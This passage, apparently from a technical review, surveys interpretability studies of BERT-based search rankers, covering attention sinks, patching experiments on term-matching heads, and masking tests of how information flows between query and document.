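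In *What are you sinking?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) studied attention sinks in models including BERT Base and XLM-RoBERTa, a larger multilingual relative. In these two models, the sink moves from the start token in early layers to the end token in deeper ones, much as Clark and colleagues found for [CLS] and [SEP]. Ruscio and colleagues argue that sinks are fixed reference points, like the origin of a coordinate system, which help the network to place other tokens. Their evidence for BERT comes from the geometry of attention maps and vectors on sentences of at most 50 tokens. It doesn't establish that BERT's accuracy depends on such reference points, and sinks at the start and end tokens can't explain the attention to full stops in the middle of a text.

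*Attention Sinks* (2025) proposes that a sink adds the same tag to every token that attends to it, so that a later layer can pick those tokens out. The paper proves that this can work in a small artificial network where only the tokens after [SEP] receive the tag. A cross-encoder could use such a tag to tell the document from the query, which would fit Qiao and colleagues' view of the markers. But the tag in the proof is extremely large, while the vectors that BERT takes from [SEP] are short. BERT's input also includes a vector that already indicates which text each token belongs to.

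The closest recent evidence on punctuation comes from models that also generate text but don't process it only from left to right. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) examines NLLB-200, a translation model whose sinks depend on a token's identity rather than its position. In this model, punctuation marks receive attention in proportion to their frequency in the training data. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies generative models that, like BERT, process text in both directions. Their sinks move during generation, often land on punctuation, and may also partly reflect token frequency.

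Even in left-to-right models, position is not the only factor. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped the start token with the 16th token. In Llama 2, the first position remained a strong sink, but the start token also became one in its new position. In Mistral, the sink mostly followed the start token.

### When punctuation and stopwords carry meaning

The no-op account explains what a head does when it finds no useful token to attend to, but a comma or stopword can sometimes be useful itself. In *Deeper Text Understanding for IR with Contextual Neural Language Modeling*, Dai and Callan tested the value of these tokens on Robust04, a collection of half a million news articles with 249 search topics. Each topic has a title of about 3 words, a description of about 14 and a narrative of about 40. One description asks about the pay and working conditions of American air traffic controllers.

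They compared the full descriptions and narratives with versions without stopwords and punctuation. Their BERT cross-encoder scored overlapping 150-word passages and gave each article the score of its highest-scoring passage. SDM is a classical method that matches words and word pairs, and Coor-Ascent is an older learning method that combines word-matching features. The figures are NDCG@20.

| Query | SDM | Coor-Ascent | BERT |
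|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.469 |
| Description, full | 0.404 | 0.422 | 0.529 |
| Description, without stopwords and punctuation | 0.427 | 0.441 | 0.503 |
| Narrative, full | 0.278 | 0.424 | 0.487 |
| Narrative, without stopwords and punctuation | 0.332 | 0.439 | 0.471 |

Removing stopwords and punctuation helped both older methods but hurt BERT, by about 5 per cent on descriptions and 3 per cent on narratives. Dai and Callan conclude that they give BERT the structure of the sentence. They illustrate this with the query "Where are wind power installations located?" and a sentence about installations in Germany. In their attention plot, the strongest link to the document's "in" comes from the query's "where", though BM25 would give both words very little weight.

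The experiment can't separate the effect of punctuation from that of stopwords, because Dai and Callan removed both together. A description shrinks from 14 words to 7, so most of the loss could come from words such as "where" and "for". Keyword lists are also unlike the sentences BERT was first trained on, which may lower its accuracy regardless of which words are removed. BERT also did not make full use of the meaning of these longer queries. When Dai and Callan deleted the conditions describing which documents are not relevant, NDCG@20 went from 0.487 to 0.489.

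### Does this attention make rankers less robust?

Zhan and colleagues left it to future studies to check whether attention to tokens such as full stops makes a ranker less robust. Softmax is one possible cause. Suppose a head divides its attention between the document's "yoga", with a softmax input of 3, and a single full stop, with an input of 2. "Yoga" gets a weight of 0.73. If the passage has five of these full stops, the weight of "yoga" falls to 0.35. Even if the full stops have value vectors of zero, the head now passes on only about half as much from "yoga". An author could then change a page's score by splitting its sentences, although other heads and later layers might compensate.

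Nobody appears to have tested this directly by adding or removing full stops and tracking both a BERT ranker's attention and its rankings. *BERT Rankers are Brittle* (2022) confirms that these models are vulnerable to small changes in a document, but it does not isolate the effect of attention to punctuation. Its attack uses gradients to find a few tokens to add or replace, so it can exploit any weakness in the model.

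Evidence from other models is mixed on whether concentrated attention hurts or helps. *ReAttn* improves rankings in rerankers that use attention weights as the relevance score by adjusting the weights for IDF and reducing their concentration on a few tokens. A cross-encoder doesn't use attention weights as its score, so concentrated attention need not harm it in the same way. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which masking the main sinks did little harm to bidirectional generative models, while removing sinks can severely damage left-to-right models. If BERT resembles the bidirectional models, it may depend less on any single sink.

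However, when Bondarenko and colleagues rounded a standard BERT's numbers to 8 bits, its perplexity in predicting hidden words rose from 4.49 to about 1,300. With the modified softmax that lets heads give weights of exactly zero, it rose only from 4.41 to 4.55. They didn't test rankings, so the size of the effect there is unknown. But a ranker built on standard BERT starts with the same outliers, and operators who want to run it in 8 bits may need a more careful rounding method than the simple one used in these tests.

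## Do some attention heads match query terms with the same terms in the document?

Kovaleva and colleagues found two heads in BERT that give high weights to words shared by two sentences, but their models did not rank documents. High weights on shared words also don't prove that a ranker uses them, since [SEP] can receive high weights and contribute almost nothing. Since 2024, researchers have therefore changed the output of individual heads in rankers and measured how the score changes.

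### How patching works

Patching means copying internal values from one run of a model into another. In *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff adapted the method to search. They started from a retrieval axiom, a rule that a good ranking method should follow. Under their axiom, if two documents are equally long, the one with more occurrences of a query term should score higher.

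One of their examples uses the query "average snowfall nyc" and a one-sentence document that gives New York's average snowfall as 75 cm per year. They add "snowfall" to the end of one copy of the document and the filler word "a" to the end of another, so both copies have the same length. The test then takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the copy with "a" and record the score.
2. Run it on the copy with "snowfall", record the score and save the output of every attention head.
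3. Run it on the copy with "a" again, but replace one head's output with the output saved from the "snowfall" run, and record the new score.

They repeat the third run for each head and calculate its impact:

impact = (patched score − score with "a") / (score with "snowfall" − score with "a")

Suppose the copy with "a" scores 100 and the copy with "snowfall" scores 104. If patching one head raises the score of the "a" copy to 103, the head's impact is 0.75, because the patch reproduces three quarters of the four-point increase. An impact of 0 means the patch made no difference. Impacts above 1 or below 0 are possible. The same method works for other parts of the model, such as the vector of one token at the start of a layer.

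This method, activation patching, measures a head's total effect on the score, including its effects through later layers. Suppose a head in layer 2 detects that "snowfall" occurs twice, and a head in layer 10 passes this information to [CLS]. Activation patching would show that both heads have a large effect, but it wouldn't show that the later head depends on the earlier one.

Path patching tests the connection between two components, a sender and a receiver. Researchers run the model on the copy with "a", insert the sender's output from the "snowfall" run, and hold every other component except the receiver at its original value. They save the receiver's new output, insert it into a final run on the "a" copy and measure the change in score. In the example, patching the path from the layer 2 head to the layer 10 head would change the score, but patching the path from the layer 2 head straight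 to the score would not. Researchers can therefore work backwards from the score, first finding the heads that affect it directly and then the heads that affect those heads.

### Repeated words in a bi-encoder

Chen and colleagues tested TAS-B, a bi-encoder with six layers of 12 heads. Because a bi-encoder reads each document without the query, its heads can only match repeated words within the document.

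The researchers retrieved 100 documents for each of about 6,800 MS MARCO queries. They kept the 100 queries for which adding a query term to the documents changed the scores most on average. This choice favours informative words. For a question about the acceptance rate at Wellesley, for example, adding "Wellesley" to a document is much more likely to raise its score than adding "the". The results may therefore not apply to common words.

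Four heads had a large impact: 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8 (0.9 is head 9 in layer 0, the first layer). Patching them reproduced the whole increase in score and more. This held for each query's top tenth of documents, but the heads had almost no effect on the bottom tenth. Chen and colleagues inferred that these heads strengthen existing evidence of relevance but can't create it. Setting the four heads' outputs to zero or replacing them with average values significantly reduced performance.

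In heads 0.9 and 1.6, the added word gave most of its attention to other occurrences of the same word. Patching head 0.9 at only the added word raised the score, and so did patching head 1.6 at only the earlier occurrences. Heads 2.3 and 3.8 did not attend to repeated words, and their effect did not come mainly from any one type of token. Chen and colleagues suggested that the two early heads detect the repetition and the two later heads use it to build the document's vector. They did not test this connection, which would require path patching.

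Two teams at the University of Amsterdam repeated the experiment. In *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025) used the original test documents and found the same four heads. But when they put the query term at the start of the document, every head had an impact close to zero, and three of the original four had the lowest impacts.

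Savolainen and colleagues also found no head with a large impact on Spanish and Chinese versions of MS MARCO, wherever they added the term. Patching the added word's vector still raised the score in both languages, and by the last layers the important information had moved to [CLS], as in English. TAS-B therefore seems to register an added query term in all these cases, but the four heads account for this only in some of them. The researchers suggest that the model may lack clear attention patterns for other languages because its original training was in English.

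An error in the original code may also have affected the results. Van Marken and Petcu (2025) report in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* that the code put the filler word in a different place from the one the original paper describes, so the two copies of a document differed by more than the intended word. With the filler in the right place, only heads 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 stood out. When they put the query term at the start, the same three heads had a negative impact.

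Chen and colleagues had also tried the reverse experiment, replacing a query term with a filler word wherever it occurred, and found no important heads. However, van Marken and Petcu found that only about 10 per cent of the documents contained the term to be replaced. For the rest, the original and altered copies were identical, so comparing them could not show whether any head mattered.

The impact formula also gives a misleading sign when an added query term lowers the score. Suppose the copy with "a" scores 100, the copy with the query term scores 99.5, and the patched run scores 100.4. The impact is 0.4 / −0.5 = −0.8, although the patch raised the score. Van Marken and Petcu found that about 8 per cent of document pairs broke the axiom in this way when they added the term to a document that already had one added copy, and 39 per cent did when it already had ten. They excluded these pairs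 from their analysis, so their results describe only the documents on which TAS-B follows the axiom.

Among the remaining pairs, Van Marken and Petcu looked for saturation, the tendency of each extra occurrence of a term to add less to the score. The average impact of two pairs of heads rose more and more slowly as the researchers added copies of the term, up to five, and they took this as evidence of saturation. But the formula divides by the increase in score, which shrinks with each copy, so a head that changed the score by the same amount every time would have a growing impact. Van Marken and Petcu warn that these small increases make the calculation unstable, and they conclude that results from this method depend strongly on how the test documents are built.

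### Thirteen heads in a cross-encoder

A cross-encoder can match query words with document words directly. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Pathway to Relevance*, looked for heads that do this in a MiniLM cross-encoder with 12 layers and 144 heads, trained on MS MARCO. They took roughly 10,000 query-document pairs used earlier by Chen and colleagues and made two new versions of each document. One version had an extra query term at the end, for example "Quebec" after a sentence about Quebec. The other had a word of similar meaning, such as "Toronto". GPT-4o suggested 20 candidates for that word, and they chose the one whose vector was most similar to the query term's.

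Lu and colleagues then used path patching to work backwards from the score. Four heads in layer 10 (counting from 0) had the largest direct effect on it. In these heads, [CLS] attends to the query tokens, with weights that partly follow their IDF. The layer 10 heads get information about matches from 13 heads in layers 0 to 8, which the paper calls Matching Heads, and from two heads in layers 8 and 9 that spread this information among the query tokens.

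In the Matching Heads, tokens attend most strongly to copies of themselves and more weakly to tokens of similar meaning. To measure this, Lu and colleagues correlated each attention weight with the similarity between the two tokens' vectors. The average correlation was 0.500 for the Matching Heads and 0.132 for the other heads. Similarity therefore accounts for about 25 per cent of the variation in weights in the Matching Heads and about 2 per cent in the others (the squares of the correlations).

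This correlation shows that the heads match tokens, but it is weak evidence that they match different words with similar meanings. Suppose the query word "yoga" has a similarity of 1 with the document's "yoga", 0.6 with "pilates" and 0.1 with three other words. A head that gives all its weight to the document's "yoga" would still have a correlation of 0.85. It is also unclear which weights the figures cover. The published paper describes attention from query tokens to document tokens, but an earlier version, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff's *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (2025), gives the same two figures for attention from any token to document tokens, which would include matches within the document.

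Path patching into the Matching Heads suggests that they find the matches themselves. Most of the information they receive about the added word comes directly from the input vectors, and very little through earlier heads or feed-forward networks. If an earlier component had found the match and passed it on, patching that component should have had a larger effect.

Lu and colleagues replaced the output of all 13 Matching Heads with average values to test whether the ranker depends on them. The scores in the table are the cross-encoder's raw outputs, which can be negative.

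| Word added to the document | Average score, full model | Average score without Matching Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Query term | 5.146 | −4.394 |
| Word of similar meaning | −1.998 | −4.611 |

Converted to probabilities of relevance, the average for the query-term documents falls from 99.4 per cent to 1.2 per cent. The gap between the two sets of documents also shrinks, from 7.1 points to 0.2. This is what we would expect if the ranker uses the Matching Heads to detect that the document contains the exact query term.

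The gap would also disappear if the ablation damaged the model so badly that it gave every document a score of about −4.5. A comparison with 13 other heads from the same layers would help distinguish these explanations, but Lu and colleagues don't report one. They also don't say whether the ablated model still ranked relevant documents above irrelevant ones.

The patching tests are also limited because they trace the effect of one word added at the end of a document. Relevant and irrelevant passages usually differ in many ways at once, including word order and which question they answer. The tests show that the Matching Heads can carry the effect of an added word, but not how much those heads contribute to ranking ordinary passages.

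Lu and colleagues studied only one cross-encoder and did not analyse its feed-forward networks. They also point out that classical formulas other than BM25 use similar term counts, so evidence of matching doesn't show that the model follows BM25 in particular.

### What happens when words repeat or documents grow?

Lu and colleagues tested whether the Matching Heads show saturation, as BM25 does. They had GPT-4o write five relevant sentences that each began with a pronoun, such as "It is in Canada," and then replaced the pronouns with the query term one by one. This produces more natural text than adding copies of a word to the end.

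In most of the Matching Heads, attention to the term rose sharply with the first occurrence and only slightly with later ones. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence that the heads account for saturation in the same way as BM25. But softmax produces a similar curve without any special training. If a query token attends to f copies of a word, and nothing else changes, their total weight is

total weight = f s / (f s + r) = f / (f + r/s)

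where s is e raised to the softmax input of one copy, and r is the sum of the same quantity for all other tokens. BM25's term-frequency part has the same shape, f (k + 1) / (f + k), for documents of average length. In the invented head from the first section, s is 20.09 for the document's "yoga" and r is 11.11. One copy of "yoga" gets a weight of 0.64, two copies get 0.78 in total, and five copies get 0.90. The flattening curve is therefore real, but any head that matches words would be likely to show it.

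Another test suggests that the Matching Heads respond to how often a query term occurs in a document, not just whether it occurs. Lu and colleagues patched the heads' outputs from documents with more and more occurrences of the term, and for most heads the signal kept rising. If the heads responded only to the term's presence, the signal would have stayed the same after the first occurrence.

The results for document length are harder to interpret. According to the formula above, irrelevant text should increase r and so reduce the attention to a matching word, just as extra full stops would. This reduction would be consistent with BM25's penalty for long documents.

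The main text of *Pathway to Relevance* reports such a fall in attention when Lu and colleagues added irrelevant sentences. But the paper's appendix and plot show that attention rose, both for words that matched the query and for words that didn't, while the relevance score fell. The earlier version also reports a rise. A rise is more likely, since the plot and the more detailed description agree.

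If the document's share of the attention grows, the query, [CLS] and [SEP] must receive less. Lu and colleagues normalise their attention totals but don't explain how, so the normalisation may account for part of the rise. They suggest that the weights mix information about matches, repetition and length, and that the model has learned to separate them, but they don't identify the components that do this. If the rise is real, more attention to a query term did not indicate a better document in this test.

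### How a head could detect a match

In *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders* (2025), Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues looked for matching heads without editing any documents. They studied MonoBERT, a cross-encoder with Nogueira and Cho's design, on passages from four years of a public search evaluation in which assessors had graded relevance from 0 to 3. Even a passage graded 0 usually has some connection to the query, because a search engine retrieved it, so the researchers added randomly chosen passages, which are unlikely to be related to the query.

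Vast and colleagues compared each head's attention between query and document for relevant and random passages. They identified the heads with much higher weights for relevant passages as matching heads. But relevant passages share more words with the query than random ones do, so any head that matches words would show this difference, whether or not it affects the score.

To get causal evidence, they divided the input into five parts ([CLS], the query, the first [SEP], the document and the last [SEP]) and blocked attention from one part to another. They measured the ranking with NDCG@10, which was 0.81 for the full model and 0.48 for a random order. Stopping document tokens from attending to each other reduced it to 0.67. Stopping the query from attending to the document gave 0.80, and the reverse gave 0.79, but neither of these drops was statistically significant. The model may be able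 to pass information about matches in either direction, so that blocking one leaves the other available.

This test blocked every head at once, so it can't show that any particular head matters. Lu and colleagues have stronger causal evidence about individual heads, but Vast and colleagues used more natural passages. Vast and colleagues' later study of three cross-encoders provides some evidence about individual heads, since it found that matching heads were among the components with the highest attributions.

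The 2025 paper also proposes how a head detects a match. A head's softmax input for query token i and document token j has the form EᵢᵀAEⱼ, where Eᵢ and Eⱼ are the tokens' current vectors and A combines the head's query and key matrices. Vast and colleagues split each vector into three parts:

Eᵢ = q + xᵢ + aᵢ and Eⱼ = d + yⱼ + bⱼ

All query tokens share q, and all document tokens share d. The parts xᵢ and yⱼ represent the meaning of the individual tokens, and aᵢ and bⱼ are what remains. The softmax input is then approximately

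EᵢᵀAEⱼ ≈ qᵀAd + xᵢᵀAyⱼ

The term qᵀAd is the same for every pair of a query token and a document token, and a high value directs attention from one text to the other. The term xᵢᵀAyⱼ is high when the two tokens match in meaning.

For the second term to work, A must give high values to pairs of similar vectors. Take the word vectors (1, 0) for "yoga" and (0, 1) for "chair". If A doubles each component and leaves it in place, "yoga" paired with "yoga" gives 2, and "yoga" paired with "chair" gives 0. If A also swaps the components, the two values switch, and the head matches each word with the other one.

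To tell these cases apart, Vast and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which breaks A into pairs of directions, uₖ and vₖ, each with a strength σₖ. They calculated the sum of σₖ (uₖ · vₖ), which is high when the paired directions point the same way. In the example, the sum is 4 for the matrix that leaves the components in place and 0 for the one that swaps them. They also checked whether qᵀAd is greater than dᵀAd, which would mean that the head scores links between the query and the document higher than links within the document.

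The heads they had identified from attention weights tended to pass both tests. This supports the proposed mechanism because the tests examine each head's learned matrix, whereas they had originally selected the heads using attention weights on particular passages. But the approximation leaves out several terms. One of these, qᵀAyⱼ, would be high if all query tokens attended strongly to certain document words, such as rare ones, whether or not those words matched the query. A head could do this as well as matching, and the simplified formula would not show it.

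### Exact words or similar meanings?

Evidence from Lu and colleagues suggests that one set of heads handles both exact matches and looser ones, such as "cars" in the query and "automobiles" in the passage. They compared each head's direct effect on the score when they added query terms with its effect when they added words of similar meaning, and found a correlation of 0.99. For the heads that pass information to the layer 10 heads, the correlation averaged 0.83. An earlier version of the paper gave this average as 1.0, so the overlap among these heads is less complete than it first appeared.

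The ranker still treats exact matches as stronger evidence. Patching the layer 10 heads changed the score more for query terms than for words of similar meaning. Before the ablation, documents with an added query term also scored 7.1 points higher on average than documents with an added similar word. Lu and colleagues don't give the average score of the original documents, so it is unclear how much adding a similar word changes the score. Their method of choosing similar words also favours the proposed mechanism, because it selects words whose vectors are already close to the query term's.

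Vast and colleagues report that heads in MonoBERT's early and middle layers seem to match the words themselves, while heads from the middle layers on seem to match tokens whose vectors already reflect their context. In a query about a river bank, for example, these later heads could link "bank" with "shore" but not with "loan". They compared attention patterns on relevant, irrelevant and random passages, and they present this evidence as a hint.

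This doesn't fit easily with the results from MiniLM, where even the Matching Heads in layer 8 took their information mainly from the input vectors, which don't depend on context. The difference may come from the models or from the test documents. A single word added after the last sentence has little context, so an experiment that uses such additions is more likely to reveal matches between words than matches between meanings in context.

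Matching by meaning can also harm a ranking. For the query "causes of left ventricular hypertrophy", a standard BERT cross-encoder put passages about the right ventricle at the top, presumably because "left" and "right" have similar vectors. *MarkedBERT* (Boualili, Moreno and Boughanem, 2020) tries to prevent such errors by marking exact matches in the input. It puts marker tokens before and after each word that the query and passage share. The markers are numbered, so "hypertrophy" has the same pair in both texts and "ventricular" has a different pair.

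Boualili and colleagues trained BERT on this marked text and reported better rankings on MS MARCO. Their attention analysis indicated that the markers drew more attention to the exact matches. The improvement suggests that the matching heads in standard BERT don't make full use of exact matches, since otherwise the markers should have helped little.

However, the attention analysis doesn't show how an ordinary ranker finds matches. The same marker tokens appear in both texts, so a head that links repeated tokens can link the markers without comparing the words they surround. The markers may also attract attention because they are special tokens. Researchers could test whether the extra attention caused the better rankings by patching the heads that attend to the markers, using the same passage with and without the markers.

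## Does information flow from the document to the query, or the other way?

When the query's "yoga" attends to the document's "yoga", an attention head adds part of the document word's value vector to the query word's vector, so information flows from the document to the query. When the document's "yoga" attends to the query's, information flows the other way, and the document word's vector comes to depend on the query. A cross-encoder can record the match in either word's vector, as long as the result reaches [CLS] before the model computes the score.

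The direction matters in practice because a search engine could compute and store document vectors in advance if they didn't depend on the query. It also matters for reading attention weights, since a plot of what the query words attend to doesn't show information flowing from the query to the document.

Each row of an attention matrix holds the weights that one token gives to every token in the input. Without the special tokens, the matrix divides into four blocks. The counts in the table are for one head, with a 10-token query and a 164-token passage.

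| Tokens that give attention | To query tokens | To document tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Query words draw on each other (100 weights) | Document information enters the query's vectors (1,640 weights) |
| Document | Query information enters the document's vectors (1,640 weights) | Document words draw on each other (26,896 weights) |

Attention from query to document can differ from attention from document to query, because a token gives attention with its query vector and receives it with its key vector. In matching heads, however, the two rise together. When Vast and colleagues compared relevant passages with random ones in three cross-encoders, heads that gave relevant passages much more attention from query to document also gave them more from document to query, almost in proportion. Researchers therefore can't tell from the weights alone which direction the ranking depends on, so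 they block one direction and check whether the ranking gets worse.

### Blocking attention in a trained ranker

In 2020, Zhan and colleagues set the weights in a block of their trained cross-encoder's attention matrix to zero and measured the ranking again. They masked different layers to see where in the network each direction of information flow mattered.

They applied the mask after softmax, so the remaining weights kept their values and no longer added up to 1. Suppose the query's "yoga" gives 0.5 of its attention to the document, 0.3 to the query and 0.2 to special tokens. Blocking attention to the document leaves the other weights at 0.3 and 0.2 and removes the document's contribution from the head's output.

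Zhan and colleagues found that the flow of information from document to query was important for ranking, and they questioned whether the reverse flow mattered much. They described three stages. In the early layers, the query and the document each build up context without attending to each other. The two texts then interact, and the last layers combine the results into a relevance score. On this account, query tokens take in information about the document, while document vectors stay largely independent of the query.

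In the deletion test that Qiao and colleagues ran in 2019, the document words that mattered most to their ranker's score often matched the question. This shows that matches matter, but not which way the information flows, because deleting "yoga" from a document removes the match whether the ranker records it in the document's vectors or in the query's. The result could mean that the ranker represents a document differently for each query, contrary to Zhan and colleagues' view, but the test doesn't establish this, so the two studies conflict less than they first appear to.

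Lu and colleagues reconcile the two views by locating each direction of flow in different layers of their MiniLM cross-encoder. In layers 0 to 8, the Matching Heads add a query-specific signal to the document vectors, as Qiao and colleagues' findings suggest. In layers 8 and 9, this signal moves into the query tokens, which fits Zhan and colleagues' account. It then moves from the query tokens to [CLS] in layer 10.

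The evidence for the later stage is weaker. In the two heads that Lu and colleagues assign to it, query tokens attend mainly to one or two of the rarer query tokens. These heads spread information within the query but don't bring any in from the document. The document information must have entered the query earlier, probably through the Matching Heads, where query tokens attend directly to document tokens. If so, the flow from document to query starts in the early layers, and the two stages overlap. Patching a head's whole output also changes the flow in both directions at once, so it can't show whether the document's vectors ever carried a signal that the ranker needed.

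### One process in three cross-encoders?

The broadest study so far, *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, combines several methods on MiniLM and on rankers built on BERT Base and BERT Large. These rankers perform about equally well, with an average NDCG@10 of 0.52 or 0.53 over ten test sets, compared with 0.41 for BM25 and 0.18 for a random order. Differences in how they work therefore don't simply reflect differences in quality.

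The BERT Base ranker serves as a control. It has 12 layers, like MiniLM, but its original training was the same as BERT Large's. MiniLM instead learned by imitating the attention patterns of a larger model. The control is imperfect because the three rankers were also fine-tuned differently.

To trace the flow, Vast and colleagues divided each head's attention matrix into 25 blocks, one for every pairing of [CLS], the query, the first [SEP], the document and the last [SEP]. They computed attributions for each block and also used a method called an information bottleneck, which looks for the smallest flow that preserves the ranker's predictions:

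1. Freeze the ranker and multiply the weights in every block by a number close to 1.
2. Train these numbers to become as small as possible while the predictions stay the same.
3. Treat the blocks whose numbers remain high as the ones that the ranker needs.

MiniLM has 144 heads, so this means training 3,600 numbers. With the trained numbers in place, NDCG@10 fell by at most 0.03 for each of the three rankers on every test set, and no drop was statistically significant. The method worked less well for BERT Large, where it was hard to remove many blocks without harming the ranking.

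The attributions and the bottleneck gave similar results for all three rankers. In the early and middle layers, the important transfers of information run within the query, within the document, and between the two in both directions. In later layers, such as layers 8 and 9 of MiniLM, they run mostly towards the query. In the last few layers they run towards [CLS], mostly from the query in MiniLM and from both the query and the document in the two larger rankers.

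This supports Zhan and colleagues' account of the later layers but revises their account of the early ones, where the query and document already exchange information. The paper isn't fully consistent on this point, because its discussion of future work again describes the early layers as processing the two texts independently.

Vast and colleagues then applied Zhan and colleagues' masking method to all three rankers, starting at the first layer and extending the mask up one layer at a time. Masking attention between document tokens barely changed the rankings until the mask reached the middle layers. Even with the mask in every layer, the rankings were far better than a random order. With all four blocks of the table masked in every layer, rankings on the MS MARCO test sets were no better than a random order. On the other collections, the BERT Base and BERT Large rankers kept part of their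 performance, perhaps because [CLS] can pass some information between the texts.

These masks block attention between the query and the document in both directions at once, along with attention within each text. They show that the ranker depends on some of this attention, but the evidence on direction comes from the attributions and the bottleneck.

### Information that leaks past the mask

Vast and colleagues blocked [CLS] in MiniLM from attending to any token except itself, in every layer. No content from the query or document could then reach [CLS], yet the ranker kept about 80 per cent of its performance, which exposed a flaw in the masking method.

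The leak occurs because the other tokens' weights are set to zero after softmax. Suppose [CLS]'s attention weight on itself is 0.6 when the passage is relevant and 0.2 when it isn't, with the rest going to other tokens. Setting those other weights to zero leaves the 0.6 and 0.2 unchanged, so the two passages still produce different weights. Setting the other tokens' softmax inputs to minus infinity instead would make [CLS]'s weight on itself 1 in both cases and stop the leak.

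The same leak affects Zhan and colleagues' experiment. Vast and colleagues consider it less serious when the mask leaves several tokens, as it does when it blocks only one direction between query and document. Still, a small drop after masking is weak evidence that a route is unimportant, because the remaining weights may carry some of that route's information.

Vast and colleagues suggest that MiniLM detects signs that a passage is irrelevant and predicts relevance when it detects none. For one query and an unrelated document, they removed all attention except that of [CLS] to itself and raised this weight from 0 to 1. MiniLM's predicted probability of relevance rose with the weight (correlation 0.92). The correlation was 0.73 for BERT Base, where the curve went both up and down, and 0.14 for BERT Large.

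Some of MiniLM's heads show more attention between query and document when the document is irrelevant, and they don't favour identical words. Strong attention between the two texts in one of these heads may therefore count against the document, though a single pair of texts can't establish this.

### What the study revises about special tokens and matching

Some transfers to [SEP] had high attributions in the BERT Base and BERT Large rankers. To find out why, Vast and colleagues checked the attributions of the feed-forward networks at [SEP]. These should also be high if [SEP] received important information, but they were low. The researchers conclude that attention to [SEP] matters because it reduces attention to other tokens, as in the no-op account.

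Masking gives a slightly different result. When [CLS] couldn't attend to the query or the document, BERT Large's rankings fell below the random level, but MiniLM's and BERT Base's stayed above it. Vast and colleagues suggest that [SEP] may hold a little information about relevance in the two smaller rankers. The leak could also explain this, because [CLS] could still attend to itself.

They also tested when information about relevance reaches [CLS], by applying the ranker's final scoring step to the [CLS] vector after each layer. Relevant and irrelevant passages got similar scores up to layer 7 in MiniLM and layer 18 in BERT Large. In BERT Base, the scores began to separate at about layer 3. This is a rough measure, because the scoring step is trained only on vectors from the last layer. But the early separation makes BERT Base a possible exception to the finding that [CLS] collects this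 information only at the end.

The study's matching results agree closely with Lu and colleagues' patching results for the same MiniLM ranker. Eight of the ten heads with the highest attributions are among Lu and colleagues' 13 Matching Heads. Ten heads chosen at random from the 144 would include about one. Because the two teams used different methods and test documents, the overlap is good evidence that these heads matter to MiniLM.

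The matching heads of BERT Large are less reliable than those of MiniLM and BERT Base when an irrelevant passage shares many words with the query. Two of its heads stood out clearly when Vast and colleagues compared relevant passages with random ones, but not when they used irrelevant passages retrieved by BM25, which have many words in common with the query. The leading heads in MiniLM and BERT Base still stood out in the BM25 comparison.

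### Training with one direction closed

Blocking attention in a trained ranker shows what that ranker relies on, but a ranker trained with the block in place might learn to work without the blocked attention. Schlatt, Fröbe and Hagen (2023) trained such a ranker in *Investigating the Effects of Sparse Attention on Cross-Encoders*. They reasoned that attention in one direction should be enough, because a ranker has to determine whether a document is relevant to a query, not the reverse.

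They started from a six-layer MiniLM cross-encoder and fine-tuned it for another 100,000 steps. Query tokens could attend only to other query tokens, while document tokens and [CLS] could attend to everything. The query's vectors were therefore the same for every document, and all matching had to happen in the document's vectors or in [CLS]. This blocked the flow of information from document to query, which Zhan and colleagues had found important.

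The ranker hardly got worse, with an average NDCG@10 of 0.615 on four years of passage-ranking tests, compared with 0.619 for full attention. Schlatt and colleagues used a test of equivalence, because failing to find a significant difference wouldn't show that two rankers are equally good. They found that the difference was within 0.02, roughly the gap between the two best systems in these evaluations.

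They also limited how far document tokens could attend within the document. With the query still closed off, a window of four tokens on each side gave an average of 0.612. When document tokens couldn't attend to their neighbours at all, the average fell to 0.560. A ranker restricted this way treats the document almost as an unordered set of words, so most of the quality on these tests doesn't depend on the document's wider context.

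Vast, Morand and colleagues (2026) tried the opposite direction in *MICE*. They fine-tuned a separate ranker for each of several masks and applied the masks before softmax, which avoids the leak. They used the 12-layer MiniLM and Ettin-32M, a small model based on ModernBERT, which is a recent update of BERT's design. The table gives NDCG@10 multiplied by 100, averaged over five training runs. BEIR is a benchmark of search collections from other domains. Each mask includes all those above it, except in the last row.

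| Attention blocked during training | MiniLM, MS MARCO tests | MiniLM, BEIR | Ettin, MS MARCO tests | Ettin, BEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 44.7 | 61.0 | 48.3 |
| Most links with special tokens | 63.9 | 46.3 | 60.8 | 47.8 |
| Also [CLS] to document | 64.0 | 50.2 | 60.9 | 48.7 |
| Also document to query | 63.0 | 49.0 | 60.1 | 46.7 |
| Also query to document in early layers | 62.6 | 47.2 | 59.9 | 42.8 |
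| Only query to document (Schlatt and colleagues' design) | 63.0 | 44.9 | not tested | not tested |

The mask on special tokens stops [SEP] from attending to any words, so its vector can't store information about the passage. Words can still attend to the [SEP] of their own text, so it can still act as an attention sink. The rankers did about as well as before on the MS MARCO tests. This is stronger evidence than the earlier masking results that ranking doesn't need information stored in [SEP].

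When document tokens also cannot attend to the query, information can travel only from the document to the query and then to [CLS]. In Schlatt and colleagues' design, the query's vectors contain no information about the document, so [CLS] can get the matches only from the document tokens. MiniLM scored 63.0 on the MS MARCO tests with either design, less than one point below its score with full attention.

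On BEIR, the design in which information flows from document to query scores 49.0, and the reverse design scores 44.9. Vast and colleagues take their results as support for their choice of direction. However, most of their gain on BEIR appeared when they stopped [CLS] from attending to the document, before they closed either direction between query and document. Closing the flow from query to document then lowered the score from 50.2 to 49.0. Schlatt and colleagues' design can't restrict [CLS] in the same way, because no information about the document would then reach the score. The gap on BEIR may therefore come from what [CLS] can attend to rather than from the direction of flow.

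### A route used and a route required

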